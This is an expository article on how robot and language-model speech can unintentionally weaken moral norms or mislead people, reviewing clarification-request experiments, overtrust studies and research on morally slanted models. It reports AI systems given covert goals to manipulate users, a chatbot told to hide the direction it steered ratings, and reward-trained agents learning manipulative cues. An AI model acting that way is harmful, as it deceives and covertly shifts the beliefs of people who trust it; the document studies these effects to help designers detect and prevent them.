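# Unintended influence in robot speech and the use of language models as robot interfaces

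## What it means for a robot's speech to influence people unintentionally

A language-capable robot understands or produces ordinary speech or text when interacting with people. Designers build such robots to tutor children, keep older people company, recommend exercise and take spoken orders in search and rescue. Speech makes the robots easy to use, because nearly everybody can already talk. It also lets robots change what people believe, what they think is permissible and what they do, and some of that change is unintended.

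*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) illustrates unintended influence with an invented exchange in which a person tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch Sean." The robot has two people named Sean on record, so it asks whether it should punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey.

A bystander who hears the robot ask which man to hit will probably conclude that it would hit one of them. The bystander may also suppose that the robot's makers had a good reason to let it hit people, or that punching Sean is acceptable in this workplace. These conclusions may be wrong. The dialogue systems that Jackson and Williams describe produce a clarification request (a question to resolve an ambiguous instruction) as soon as they find two candidates for a name, before any other component has worked out what the person wants or whether it is permissible. The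 same robot might have a moral reasoning component that would block every punch, but the bystander has no way of knowing that.

### Influence that nobody aimed at

A robot's speech influences people unintentionally when it changes their beliefs, moral judgements or behaviour in ways that neither the robot's designers nor its operators intended.

A robot's speech influences people only if it changes them in some way, so an error alone doesn't count. If a robot announces snow to a family looking out at July sunshine, the statement is false but has no effect on them. Speech can also influence people without being false, since the question about the two Seans contains no false statement. The words alone don't show whether influence has occurred. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which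 the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The experimenters had given the model a covert goal, so this was deliberate influence, but a machine's words are also an unreliable guide to their effect on the listener when the influence is unintended.

Unintended influence differs from persuasion in that nobody intends it. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defines persuasion as an attempt to change behaviour, feelings or thoughts, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas has not persuaded them. On his account, machines have no intentions of their own but inherit them from the people who design them, give them to others, or adopt them to change their own habits. The same robot can therefore persuade one person and unintentionally influence another. Its nagging about exercise is persuasion if its owner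 bought it for that purpose, but its influence is unintended if its cheerful talk about pushing through pain leads her visiting neighbour to ignore his physiotherapist.

Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case. Rational persuasion offers evidence openly and leaves the person free to weigh it. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is a clear example of deliberate and hidden influence, because it had written instructions never to state the direction in which it was guiding people's ratings. The robot that asked about Sean was not trying to guide people in any direction.

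Other cases are harder to sort. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that a system can learn manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted, either by imitating human text that contains it or because its training rewards approval, clicks or viewing time. They describe such behaviour along four axes:

- incentives, meaning whether influencing people raised the system's reward in training
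- intent, meaning whether the behaviour comes from something like planning towards a goal
- covertness, meaning how far the person is unaware of the attempt
- harm.

A companion robot whose training rewarded long conversations might sound hurt whenever its owner says goodnight. If nobody at the company asked for that, its effect on the owner's bedtime is unintended, but it still scores high on incentives and probably on covertness. The Sean question scores nothing on either. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the robot, because the hurt tone calls for a change in the training reward, while the question calls for a change in the order in which the software does things.

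Philosophers disagree about whether to call the hurt tone manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, lists several views, some of which hold that manipulation requires intention and others that it doesn't. The most useful view for engineers defines manipulation by a lack of care about how one's influence works. *Interpersonal Manipulation* defends an account of this kind, on which a negligent influencer can manipulate without intending to. Something similar could be true of a designer who took too little care over how a machine would affect its users. Calling an influence "unintended" therefore describes what people aimed at but doesn't excuse them. A team that ships a robot knowing that its questions can imply a willingness to hurt someone will have difficulty claiming that the effect was an accident.

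### Five routes from speech to a changed mind

The influence in the Sean exchange comes from an implied willingness to act, and the same thing can happen over much smaller matters. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams describe a robot that knows of two women with phones and is told to "break her phone." The robot asks whether to break Shauna's or Leah's, and everyone in the room wrongly concludes that it is willing to break one of them.

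A simpler way for a robot to influence someone unintentionally is to say something false that the person believes. Suppose a care robot tells a man that he has already taken his morning tablet, because its log has the wrong date, and he skips the dose. Unlike the family in the July sunshine, he can't check what the robot said by looking out of the window.

Speech can also change what people do without changing what they believe. If a robot at a shop entrance asks a customer for her phone number, she might give it because ignoring a direct question feels rude. Jackson and Williams cite earlier experiments in which robots influenced people through both direct persuasion and implicit pressure to conform.

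A robot can also influence people unintentionally by responding weakly to a remark or not responding at all. For example, a man might tell a sexist joke beside an office robot, which replies only that the meeting room is free. Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, argue that people may take such a response, or silence, as a sign that the remark was not serious, or even as tacit approval. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation because the experiment they cite tested a robot's question, not its silence.

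Finally, a robot can influence people through the identity they infer from its voice, accent, choice of words and body. If a hotel gives its apologetic reception robot a woman's voice and its security robot a man's, the choice suggests to guests that women serve and men command, whether or not the manager thought about it. Williams and colleagues note that people judge a robot's harshness by the same gendered standards they apply to human politeness. They doubt that a "neutral" voice would avoid the problem, because people apply ideas about gender and race to speech so pervasively.

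### Why people hear intentions in a machine

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means from her words. People in a conversation assume that the other party is cooperating, which means contributing what their shared purpose requires at that point. Grice spelled out this cooperative principle in four groups of maxims. A speaker should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), say only what she believes and has evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). If a remark taken literally seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning, called an implicature, that would make the remark cooperative.

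Taken literally, the robot's reply about Sean asks for a surname. The robot would need the surname only to throw a punch, so a listener who assumes the question is relevant concludes that the robot is prepared to throw one. This reasoning works for human speakers, but it fails here because the software was only responding to a name that had two matches.

Speakers can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding "not that I'd punch either of them". Jackson and Williams point out that a later refusal doesn't cancel it. If the person answers "Bailey" and the robot declines, the bystander learns that it won't punch Bailey but still has reason to think it might punch McColl.

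Grice's theory explains how people interpret a speaker, but not why they would treat a machine as one. According to the "computers as social actors" hypothesis, from 1994 work by Nass, Steuer and Tauber, they do so because they apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even though computers have no feelings. Fogg writes that users seem to respond this way when a computer has lifelike features such as a voice, plays a role such as coach or pet, or follows social conventions such as greetings and turn-taking. A talking robot usually does all three.

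Jackson and Williams go further with their "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis. People blame robots for what they do, much as they blame one another. A community creates and maintains its moral norms, the shared rules about what is permissible, and members weaken a norm when they break it or seem willing to. If people perceive a robot as a member of the community, its apparent willingness to break a norm should weaken that norm too. The argument depends only on how people perceive the robot, not on whether it really is a moral agent.

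A robot's speech has this kind of influence only if people see the robot as both social and moral. Jackson and Williams contrast talking robots with self-driving cars, which people hold to moral standards but don't see as social, and with Kismet, an expressive robot built at MIT that people found sociable but that could do almost nothing to help or harm anyone. People can see a talking robot with arms as sociable and also hold it to moral standards.

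It is less clear how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. The same researchers concede that people may blame robots less than humans and judge them by different moral standards. In their clarification-request experiments, a robot's question raised people's ratings of a forbidden act. When they wrote, however, these experiments had no group that watched a human ask the same question, so nobody could say whether a robot's influence was stronger or weaker than a person's. Some of the effect might also arise because listeners treat the robot as a source of factual information ("perhaps those computers are junk") without regarding it as a moral agent.

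### Trust in competence and ethical trust

In *Voice in the Machine*, Williams and colleagues argue that people will listen to a talking robot even on subjects where it has no competence. A physical body by itself promotes trust and compliance, and language by itself makes a machine seem humanlike and intelligent. They expect the combination to lead to overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its actual reliability justifies. They also expect this overtrust to go far beyond what smart speakers or on-screen characters produce.

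They add that this trust is likely to be ethical trust as well as "capacity trust". Capacity trust is confidence that the robot can do the job. Ethical trust is confidence that it means well and knows right from wrong. If a robot drops cups, people soon stop trusting its grip because they can see it fail. There is no comparably obvious sign when a robot has been a poor guide to what is acceptable, so misplaced ethical trust can last much longer.

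*Voice in the Machine* is an opinion column and doesn't measure these effects. Its first recommendation is that robotics researchers avoid using large language models to generate robot speech, because such models are often very fluent but not very accurate or appropriate. Models have become much more accurate since August 2023, but the argument about trust still holds, because people have better reason to believe a robot that is nearly always right and will be less prepared when it is wrong.

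### How robots come up with their sentences

Older robot dialogue systems process speech through a chain of separate parts. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) lists the usual ones: speech recognition turns sound into text, an intent classifier identifies the type of request, a dialogue manager chooses a response, and a speech synthesiser voices it. Many systems also use a parser, which breaks the sentence into an action and its objects. Hand-written rules then pick a template, such as "Should I [action] [first option] or [second option]?", and fill in the blanks. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes the classical way of commanding robots as a fixed library of skills with text labels. With enough time, a designer could list every kind of sentence such a system might say, but the list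 would not show what each sentence would imply in every setting, and the Sean problem arose without any language model.

A language model produces fluent text after training on very large amounts of it. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training and written instructions push those probabilities towards helpful and polite answers. The wording is new each time, so no designer can review it in advance, and nothing in this process checks whether the man's tablet is still in the box. Any consistent bias in the probabilities also reaches everyone who talks to the model. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) raises the possibility that models which consistently reflect one set of moral principles gradually change their users' principles.

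### Two numbers for reading the experiments

Researchers usually look for unintended influence by comparing groups of people who heard different things from a robot. A common measure is the permissibility rating, a participant's score for how morally acceptable an action is, often from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, if the coin is biased to land heads 80% of the time, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if it is fair. The ratio is a Bayes factor of about 6.9 in favour of the bias. How likely the coin is to be biased also depends on how common biased coins are. If only one in a thousand is biased, this one is still almost certainly fair. A factor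 below 1 favours the other hypothesis, so the method can also provide evidence that an effect is absent. Jackson and Williams follow the convention that a factor above 100 is "decisive".

Effect size, written d or δ, is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose people who heard a troubling question from a robot rate an action 3.5 on average, people who heard a harmless one rate it 2.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5. Then d is 1.5 divided by 1.5, or 1, which researchers generally call large. If the scores were spread twice as widely, the same difference would give a d of 0.5. A study with enough participants can produce a very large Bayes factor for an effect too small to matter, so it helps to check both numbers.

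## Recognising the problem: how a robot's question can weaken a moral norm

As the question about the two Seans showed, a robot can ask which person to hit before its moral check has run. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) trace the steps that lead to such a question in DIARC, a research architecture that connects a robot's hearing, memory, planning and speech. As far as they knew, no other robot architecture could both reason about morals and ask for clarification.

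Suppose that someone says "Destroy the notebook" in a room with a red notebook and a green one. DIARC originally handled the order like this:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. A parser turns the text into a logical formula, roughly "the human wants the robot to destroy X".
3. A set of rules looks for indirect requests. "Can you get the ball?" is literally a question about ability, but the rules treat it as an order to get the ball.
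4. The reference resolution component searches for X among the things the robot knows about, estimates how probable each candidate is and drops the improbable ones.
5. If one candidate remains, the order goes to the goal manager, which checks whether obeying would involve a forbidden action. If several remain, the robot immediately asks which one the person means.

The robot runs its moral check only on orders that could refer to just one object. If there is one mug in the room and someone says "Destroy the mug", the robot refuses. If there are two notebooks and the same person says "Destroy the notebook", it asks whether to destroy the green one or the red one. A team that tests the robot only with unambiguous orders will see it refuse every time and may conclude that it is safe.

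Designers had sensible reasons for this order of steps. They had in mind requests for objects such as cups and boxes, where a quick question is less trouble than fetching the wrong thing. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) add in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* that the software isn't yet processing any action at this stage, so a moral component would have nothing to evaluate. The robot asks because it needs a value for X before it can finish processing the sentence.

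### The same trigger in newer systems

Language models now write many of these questions, but the trigger is often still ambiguity. The robot in *Take That for Me* (2025) works out what a person means by words such as "that" when the object is out of view. If it can't identify the object, a language model writes a clarifying question. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a prompt describes the instruction as ambiguous and directs the model to present the available options politely and output only the question. A model that follows this prompt cannot refuse the instruction, unless another component has already screened it.

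Language models may also ask such questions more readily than people do. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with a language model on building tasks with blocks. People rarely asked directly about an ambiguous phrase, and tended to go ahead and then check with a question such as "like that?". The language model stopped and offered the two possible readings. This form of question is helpful with blocks, but it also caused the problem with the two Seans.

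*CATWAY* (2026), a method for choosing between executing, asking and refusing, penalises asking about a forbidden order. Its prompt sets a penalty of 20 for executing such an order, 2 for asking about it and 0 for refusing it. For an order that is merely ambiguous, the penalties are 5 for executing, 0 for asking and 3 for refusing. If the robot gives probability q to the order being forbidden and 1 − q to its being merely ambiguous, the expected penalty is 2q for asking and 3(1 − q) for refusing. Asking therefore has the lowest expected penalty whenever q is below 0.6, so a robot that thinks an order is as likely as not to be forbidden will still ask about it. If the operator raised the penalty for asking about a forbidden order from 2 to 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.23.

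Benchmarks can also hide this fault. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots hold back when they should. It includes a prompt that uses "abstain" both for asking which object a person means and for declining an unsafe task. A robot that asks whom to hit therefore counts as abstaining, and anyone who counted only abstentions would miss the problem.

### Why refusing to punch Alice doesn't protect Bob

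In another invented exchange from the 2022 paper, a person tells a robot to punch "the student" and the robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob. When he says Alice, the robot replies, "I cannot punch Alice because it is forbidden."

As with the two Seans, the question implies that the robot would punch at least one of the students. Jackson and Williams add that if the robot would refuse either way, the question breaks Grice's maxim of quantity as well as his maxim of relation, because the robot is asking for more information than it needs.

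The refusal doesn't cancel the implication that the robot would punch either Alice or Bob. Since the robot says it won't punch Alice, the listener could even conclude that it would punch Bob. A listener who takes "it is forbidden" to cover all punching will be reassured, but one who takes it to cover only punching Alice won't be. "I won't punch anyone" would contradict the implication directly, although the listener would still have believed something false for a few seconds.

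No experiment has tested this argument about refusals. The dialogues participants read or watched all ended with the robot's question or, in one later comparison group, with an immediate refusal. Jackson and Williams concede that continuing the dialogue to the later refusal might shrink the effect, but doubt it would remove it.

### The reading experiments

Williams and colleagues ran the first test in 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They asked 47 people in the United States to imagine a robot with "rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

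| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot obey an order to destroy one? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

Participants' own permissibility ratings rose by about 1.4 points but stayed just below the midpoint of 4, so on average people became unsure about destroying the computer but did not come to approve of it. The standard deviation also grew, from 1.85 to 2.38, which suggests that some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all. Even before the robot asked anything, the average participant thought the robot was slightly more likely than not to obey, despite its ethical training.

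Everybody in this study read the troubling question, so the ratings might have risen because people answered twice, or because any clarifying question makes a robot seem compliant. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, added a control group to address both possibilities. Of 60 new participants, 31 read about a robot that asked which computer to destroy and 29 read about a robot that asked which computer to inspect. Both groups rated how permissible it was to destroy a computer before and after reading the question. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, with a Bayes factor of 9397.6 for the robot's supposed view and 106.8 for participants' own view.

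### The video experiment

In their 2019 study, Jackson and Williams replaced the imagined robot with videos of Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid made by SoftBank Robotics. They recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and dropped two who couldn't pick Pepper out of four pictures at the end, which left 29 in each group.

All participants first watched a fifteen-second clip in which a person greets Pepper and asks whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper replies that it has been running all night and gestures towards one of two computers. The clip introduced the robot and made clear that the computers mattered. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the robot would think it permissible to knock over one of the computers, and whether they thought it would be permissible for the robot to do so.

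Participants next watched a ten-second clip. In the control group's version, the person says "Please inspect the computer", and Pepper asks whether to inspect the left one or the right one. In the other version, the person says "Please knock over the computer", and Pepper asks which one to knock over. Participants gave the same two ratings again, and Jackson and Williams compared how much each group's ratings had risen.

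| | Robot's supposed view | Participant's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for a difference between groups | 331.1 | 309.6 |
| Effect size (median estimate) | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 95% credible interval for the effect size | 0.45 to 1.61 | 0.49 to 1.60 |
| Replication Bayes factor | 1773.8 | 2103.5 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the starting assumptions. The paper gives the upper end of the first interval as 1.61 in its text and 1.51 in a caption. If the rises follow a bell curve, an effect of one standard deviation means that a random person from the "knock over" group would show a larger rise than a random person from the control group about 76% of the time. At the ends of the intervals, that figure would be about 63% and 87%. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the groups differed, but the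 size of the difference is much less certain.

A second analysis predicted each person's later rating from the earlier one, with and without information about which clip the person had seen. Including the clip made the data 16,511 times more probable for ratings of the robot's supposed view and 3,737 times more probable for ratings of participants' own view.

The replication analysis compared the video results with the earlier reading experiment. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which states how probable each effect size is before the new data come in. For their main analysis, Jackson and Williams chose a broad prior centred on zero. For the replication analysis, they used the effect sizes estimated from the controlled reading experiment as their prior, and tested whether an effect of about that size predicted the video data better than no effect. Both analyses use data from the same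 58 people, but the replication factors are larger than 331.1 and 309.6 because data that match a specific prediction support it more strongly than they would support a vague one.

The video study changed several details of the earlier design. Participants watched a conversation instead of imagining that they were taking part in it. They saw a particular robot talking to someone who seemed to be a colleague, and the act changed from destroying a computer to knocking one over. The effect still appeared, so an oddity in the original wording is unlikely to explain it.

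### What the two ratings measure

The rating of the robot's supposed view measures a belief about the robot. When it rises, people have misunderstood how the robot would behave, and they may trust it less or expect it to do things it would never do. Their own morals might be unaffected, since a person can believe the robot would wreck the lab and still think that would be wrong.

If that were all that happened, participants' ratings of their own view would have stayed flat, but they rose by about as much. This rise is the evidence for a weakened norm. Participants rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers in that setting, not whether they could do so themselves. Jackson and Williams therefore claim only that people applied the norm less strictly in that setting.

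It is also unclear what participants inferred. Some may have decided that damaging equipment is less serious than they had thought. Others may have kept the norm but changed their view of the facts, for example by supposing that the computers were already broken or that the robot's maker had a good reason for letting it push them over. Either inference would raise the rating. But a person who has come to take property damage lightly might carry that attitude outside the laboratory, while a person who thinks that two particular computers are junk probably won't. Jackson and Williams suggest live experiments with interviews to find out which inferences people make.

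### Bystanders

People in the reading experiments imagined giving the order themselves, while those in the video experiment watched someone else give it. Jackson and Williams compared the groups exposed to the troubling question in each format and found a Bayes factor of 0.3 for a difference on both ratings. This means the data were about three times more probable if the two formats had the same effect than if their effects differed. They interpret this to mean that a bystander may be as susceptible to the robot's influence as the person it is talking to. If so, a robot in a busy ward could affect everyone within earshot.

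They call for further research on this, and the caution is justified because a factor of three is weak evidence. The formats also differed in other ways that could have cancelled out, since watching a real robot may strengthen the effect while being an onlooker may weaken it. Jackson goes further in *Toward Morally Sensitive Robotic Communication* and concludes that the results hold for both observers and people interacting with the robot. However, the participants had only read about or watched an interaction, and none had taken part in one.

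### Did the robot's question cause the change?

Ratings rose less in the "inspect" group, where the robot asked an ordinary clarifying question. But the other group also heard a person order the robot to knock over a computer, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this order alone could have caused the change.

Other research makes this plausible. Taeshik Gong's team at Hanyang University found that seeing a customer mistreat a service robot can make incivility seem normal to onlookers, though it can also make them sympathise with the robot (*Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Times Higher Education). In his doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) adds that the person in the Pepper videos was otherwise polite and reasonable, so viewers may have assumed there was a good reason for the order.

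Jackson replies that participants clearly thought knocking over a computer was wrong when they first rated it, with average ratings between 1.8 and 2.6 for their own view. This rules out that they never minded, but the person's order could still have changed their minds, because they gave those ratings before they heard it. The thesis proposes taking the first ratings after the person's order and before the robot's question, so that any later rise couldn't come from the order alone.

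There is some evidence that the robot's reply affects how people judge the act. In the cash-box experiment from the 2022 paper, people who heard the robot respond to a human's order to steal by asking "which one?" rated the theft as more permissible than people who heard it refuse. Both groups heard the same order, so the order can't explain the difference. But nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the refusal may have lowered the ratings as much as the question raised them.

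Jackson and Williams also mention that repeated exposure may make an idea seem less shocking. This explanation seems weaker. Both groups read about knocking over a computer in two questionnaires, and the "knock over" group heard it mentioned only twice more, in one short clip. Those two extra mentions would have to account for a difference of a full standard deviation.

Together, the experiments make it very likely that the whole exchange, both the order and the robot's question, leads people to judge the act less strictly. The question probably contributes, but nobody knows how much.

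### What the experiments leave out, and who has repeated them

All these participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, where the pool of regular survey-takers has its own biases. They judged only two kinds of wrong, damage to a computer and, in the cash-box experiment, theft. People may hold firmer views about punching someone. Participants rated their opinions on a scale, but nobody observed whether they would help the robot push, try to stop it or treat equipment more carelessly afterwards. The first study took 4.2 minutes on average, and no one contacted participants again to see whether the change had lasted. Jackson and Williams write that the influence would be much more worrying if it altered behaviour.

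As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated the experiment. The original 2018 study, the controlled reading study, the video study and the cash-box experiment all came from the same laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) published a replication with 200 online participants, but it concerned how robots should word their refusals, not whether a question weakens a norm. This is thin support for a finding discussed since 2018. It still justifies checking a robot for the fault, because the check takes little effort and a robot that seems willing to hit people is a problem even if nobody's morals change.

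### Checking a robot's reflex utterances

Jackson and Williams suspect that other parts of a dialogue system bypass moral reasoning in the same way as the clarifying question. To find them, a team can list everything the robot can say before its moral check finishes, including fixed phrases, templates and text a language model generates from a separate prompt. The team can then consider what each utterance would imply if the robot said it after an order it ought to refuse.

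For example, imagine a visitor in a care home who points at a sleeping resident and tells the robot, "Bring me her purse."

| The robot's reply | What triggers it | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "The brown one or the black one?" | Two objects match | It will take one of them |
| "Okay." | The speech recogniser has a complete sentence | It has agreed |
| "You want me to bring her purse, is that right?" | The transcription is uncertain | It will do so if the visitor says yes |
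| "One moment." | The planner needs more time | It has started |
| "I can't reach it." | The check on physical ability runs first | It would take the purse if it could reach |
| "Sorry, I didn't catch that." | There is no usable transcription | Nothing about its willingness |

Experiments have tested only the "which one?" question. The other rows apply the same reasoning to different phrases, and some of those phrases may be harmless.

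The test orders must be forbidden and also trigger the reflex. A clear order to take the only purse in the room may go straight to the moral check and be refused correctly, so the team also needs orders that are ambiguous, mumbled or physically impossible. Somebody who doesn't know how the software works should then listen to each exchange and say whether this robot would do what was ordered and whether doing it is acceptable here. If either answer is "yes" or "maybe", the moral check should run before the robot says that line.

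## Estimating what a fluent language model adds to the risk

A team can check a template robot's reflex utterances because there are only a few kinds of them. A robot that fills in "Should I [action] the [first option] or the [second option]?" from a list of 20 actions and 50 objects can produce 49,000 different questions, but the team has only one pattern to consider because they all imply a willingness to act. A language model's replies don't share a pattern like this. Even if the model had only three plausible word pieces to choose from at each of 30 steps, it could produce about 200 trillion replies, and these might raise different problems, such as flattery or invented facts.

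A language model can state falsehoods fluently, agree with whatever the listener has just said, adapt to what it knows about her, and lean the same way on moral questions in every conversation. Researchers have measured how much such behaviour influences people, but mostly by prompting a model to behave that way on purpose, so their results don't show how often an ordinary robot would do it.

### False answers, with and without feedback

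*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily people accept false answers from a model. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct.

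The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and never with others. The first two experiments also had a group whose advisor was right half the time. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question? | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
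|---|---|---|---|
| First: 123 students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second: 128 students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third: 106 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third: 97 students, confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount a bad advisor, although in the first experiment 61% still followed it after four errors in a row. People without feedback didn't learn (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). In the third experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Almost half of the students in the bottom right-hand cell gave up that correct answer.

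People readily accepted the advisor's answers from the first conversation, and their trust fell only when feedback exposed its errors. Even then, they couldn't tell why it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants with the always-wrong advisor thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been instructed to mislead them.

The third experiment also comes close to comparing a template with a language model. Instead of a conversation, another 217 students saw a fixed message that stated the assistant's answer without reasons. On the last question, the message persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for conversations. The 25-point gap is a rough estimate of what free conversation adds. It may be too high for most robots, since a designer can write reasons into a template and few robots are instructed to defend a false answer.

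Users can easily discover a robot's mistakes on some subjects but not on others. If a hospital robot gives a visitor the wrong closing time for the pharmacy, she finds the door locked and trusts the robot less next time. If it recommends a useless stretch for her hip, she may never know, because hips get better and worse for many reasons. A team can sort the robot's topics by how easily users would discover a false answer before deciding where one would do the most damage.

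In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors without telling participants which kind they had. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with humans 65% of the time. A better record of correct answers also increased trust in the model far more than trust in humans. On the last question, 90% of participants followed a model that had been right four times and 55% followed one that had been right twice, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. This supports the earlier worry that people will be least prepared for an error by a robot that is nearly always right.

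### Supporting detail and tone of voice

Language models tend to add facts and figures to their answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured the effect of such detail separately from the effect of tone. Their 304 participants rated a claim on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100, read an AI system's response, and then adjusted the slider. Detailed responses had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while sparse ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

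Hedged responses moved people's beliefs an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 and neutral ones 15.6. Extra detail added about 3.7 points. Neutral responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, while emphatic ones were not. The model used a neutral tone by default, so a team that doesn't specify a tone for its robot gets the most persuasive of the three.

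The AI's answers to factual claims in this experiment were always correct. An invented statistic would presumably sound just as convincing, and a robot's made-up explanation of its own actions can similarly create false trust.

Participants also misjudged which side the AI's response took in 9.8% of trials, even though they had the text in front of them. People who moved away from the AI's position had often misunderstood it. Misunderstandings may be more common when someone listens to a robot in a noisy corridor, because they can't go back over what it said. A misunderstanding can change a belief even when nobody intends to persuade and the robot says nothing false.

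### One moral outlook for many listeners

A slight moral leaning matters more in a model than in a person because it doesn't average out across copies. If a hospital has a hundred porters who chat with patients, some will care most about rules and others about results, so their influences will partly cancel out. A hundred robots running the same model would all have the same leaning.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports two experiments on such leanings, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave one version of the model a deontological outlook, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. They gave another a utilitarian outlook, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions before judging it again. Two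 weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

The researchers used a method called process dissociation to measure the two inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act serves the greater good, so the principles conflict. In the other ten the harm outweighs the benefit, so the act is wrong under both principles. Let U be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and D the probability that she follows the rule against harm when she doesn't decide by outcomes. She rejects the harmful act with probability U + (1 − U)D when the principles agree, and with probability (1 − U)D when they conflict. The difference between these probabilities is U. If she rejects nine of ten acts when the principles agree and four of ten when they conflict, U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

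Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, with each group leaning more towards the view its model argued for. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The paper presents this as evidence that people had internalised the models' arguments. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas both times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

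The second experiment, with 274 people, added a control group that never talked to a model and asked all participants about 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. People who talked to the deontological model became more deontological than the control group (d = 0.77), and this shift was associated with less support for ten of the policies. The utilitarian model also changed people's inclinations, but the researchers found no resulting effect on support for any policy.

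Of these results, the policy finding looks most like unintended influence, because the models had not discussed the policies. It is less certain than the main effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to models but couldn't randomly assign their moral inclinations, so the link from inclination to policy depends on a statistical model.

A robot that mostly makes everyday conversation is also unlikely to produce shifts this large. Participants worked through 20 dilemmas in a row with a model that had one strict outlook. An ordinary model's leanings are weaker and come up less often, although its users may talk to it for years.

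### What the model knows about its listener

A template robot treats all listeners alike unless somebody programs an exception, whereas a language model adapts to whatever its prompt contains about them. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) propose the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model to explain how this affects influence. In this theory, an agent's knowledge shapes how it talks, which shapes people's opinions of the agent and its message, and these opinions affect whether they comply. The theory covers three kinds of knowledge: self-knowledge (the agent's role and personality), user-knowledge (facts about the listener) and context-knowledge (facts about the topic and surroundings).

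Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge is power?*, tested a reduced version of the theory online with 113 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Participants typed to Charlie, a chat agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The screen showed Charlie as a Pepper robot and played video clips of Pepper's gestures. (The same team had also run a 12-person pilot with a physical Pepper.)

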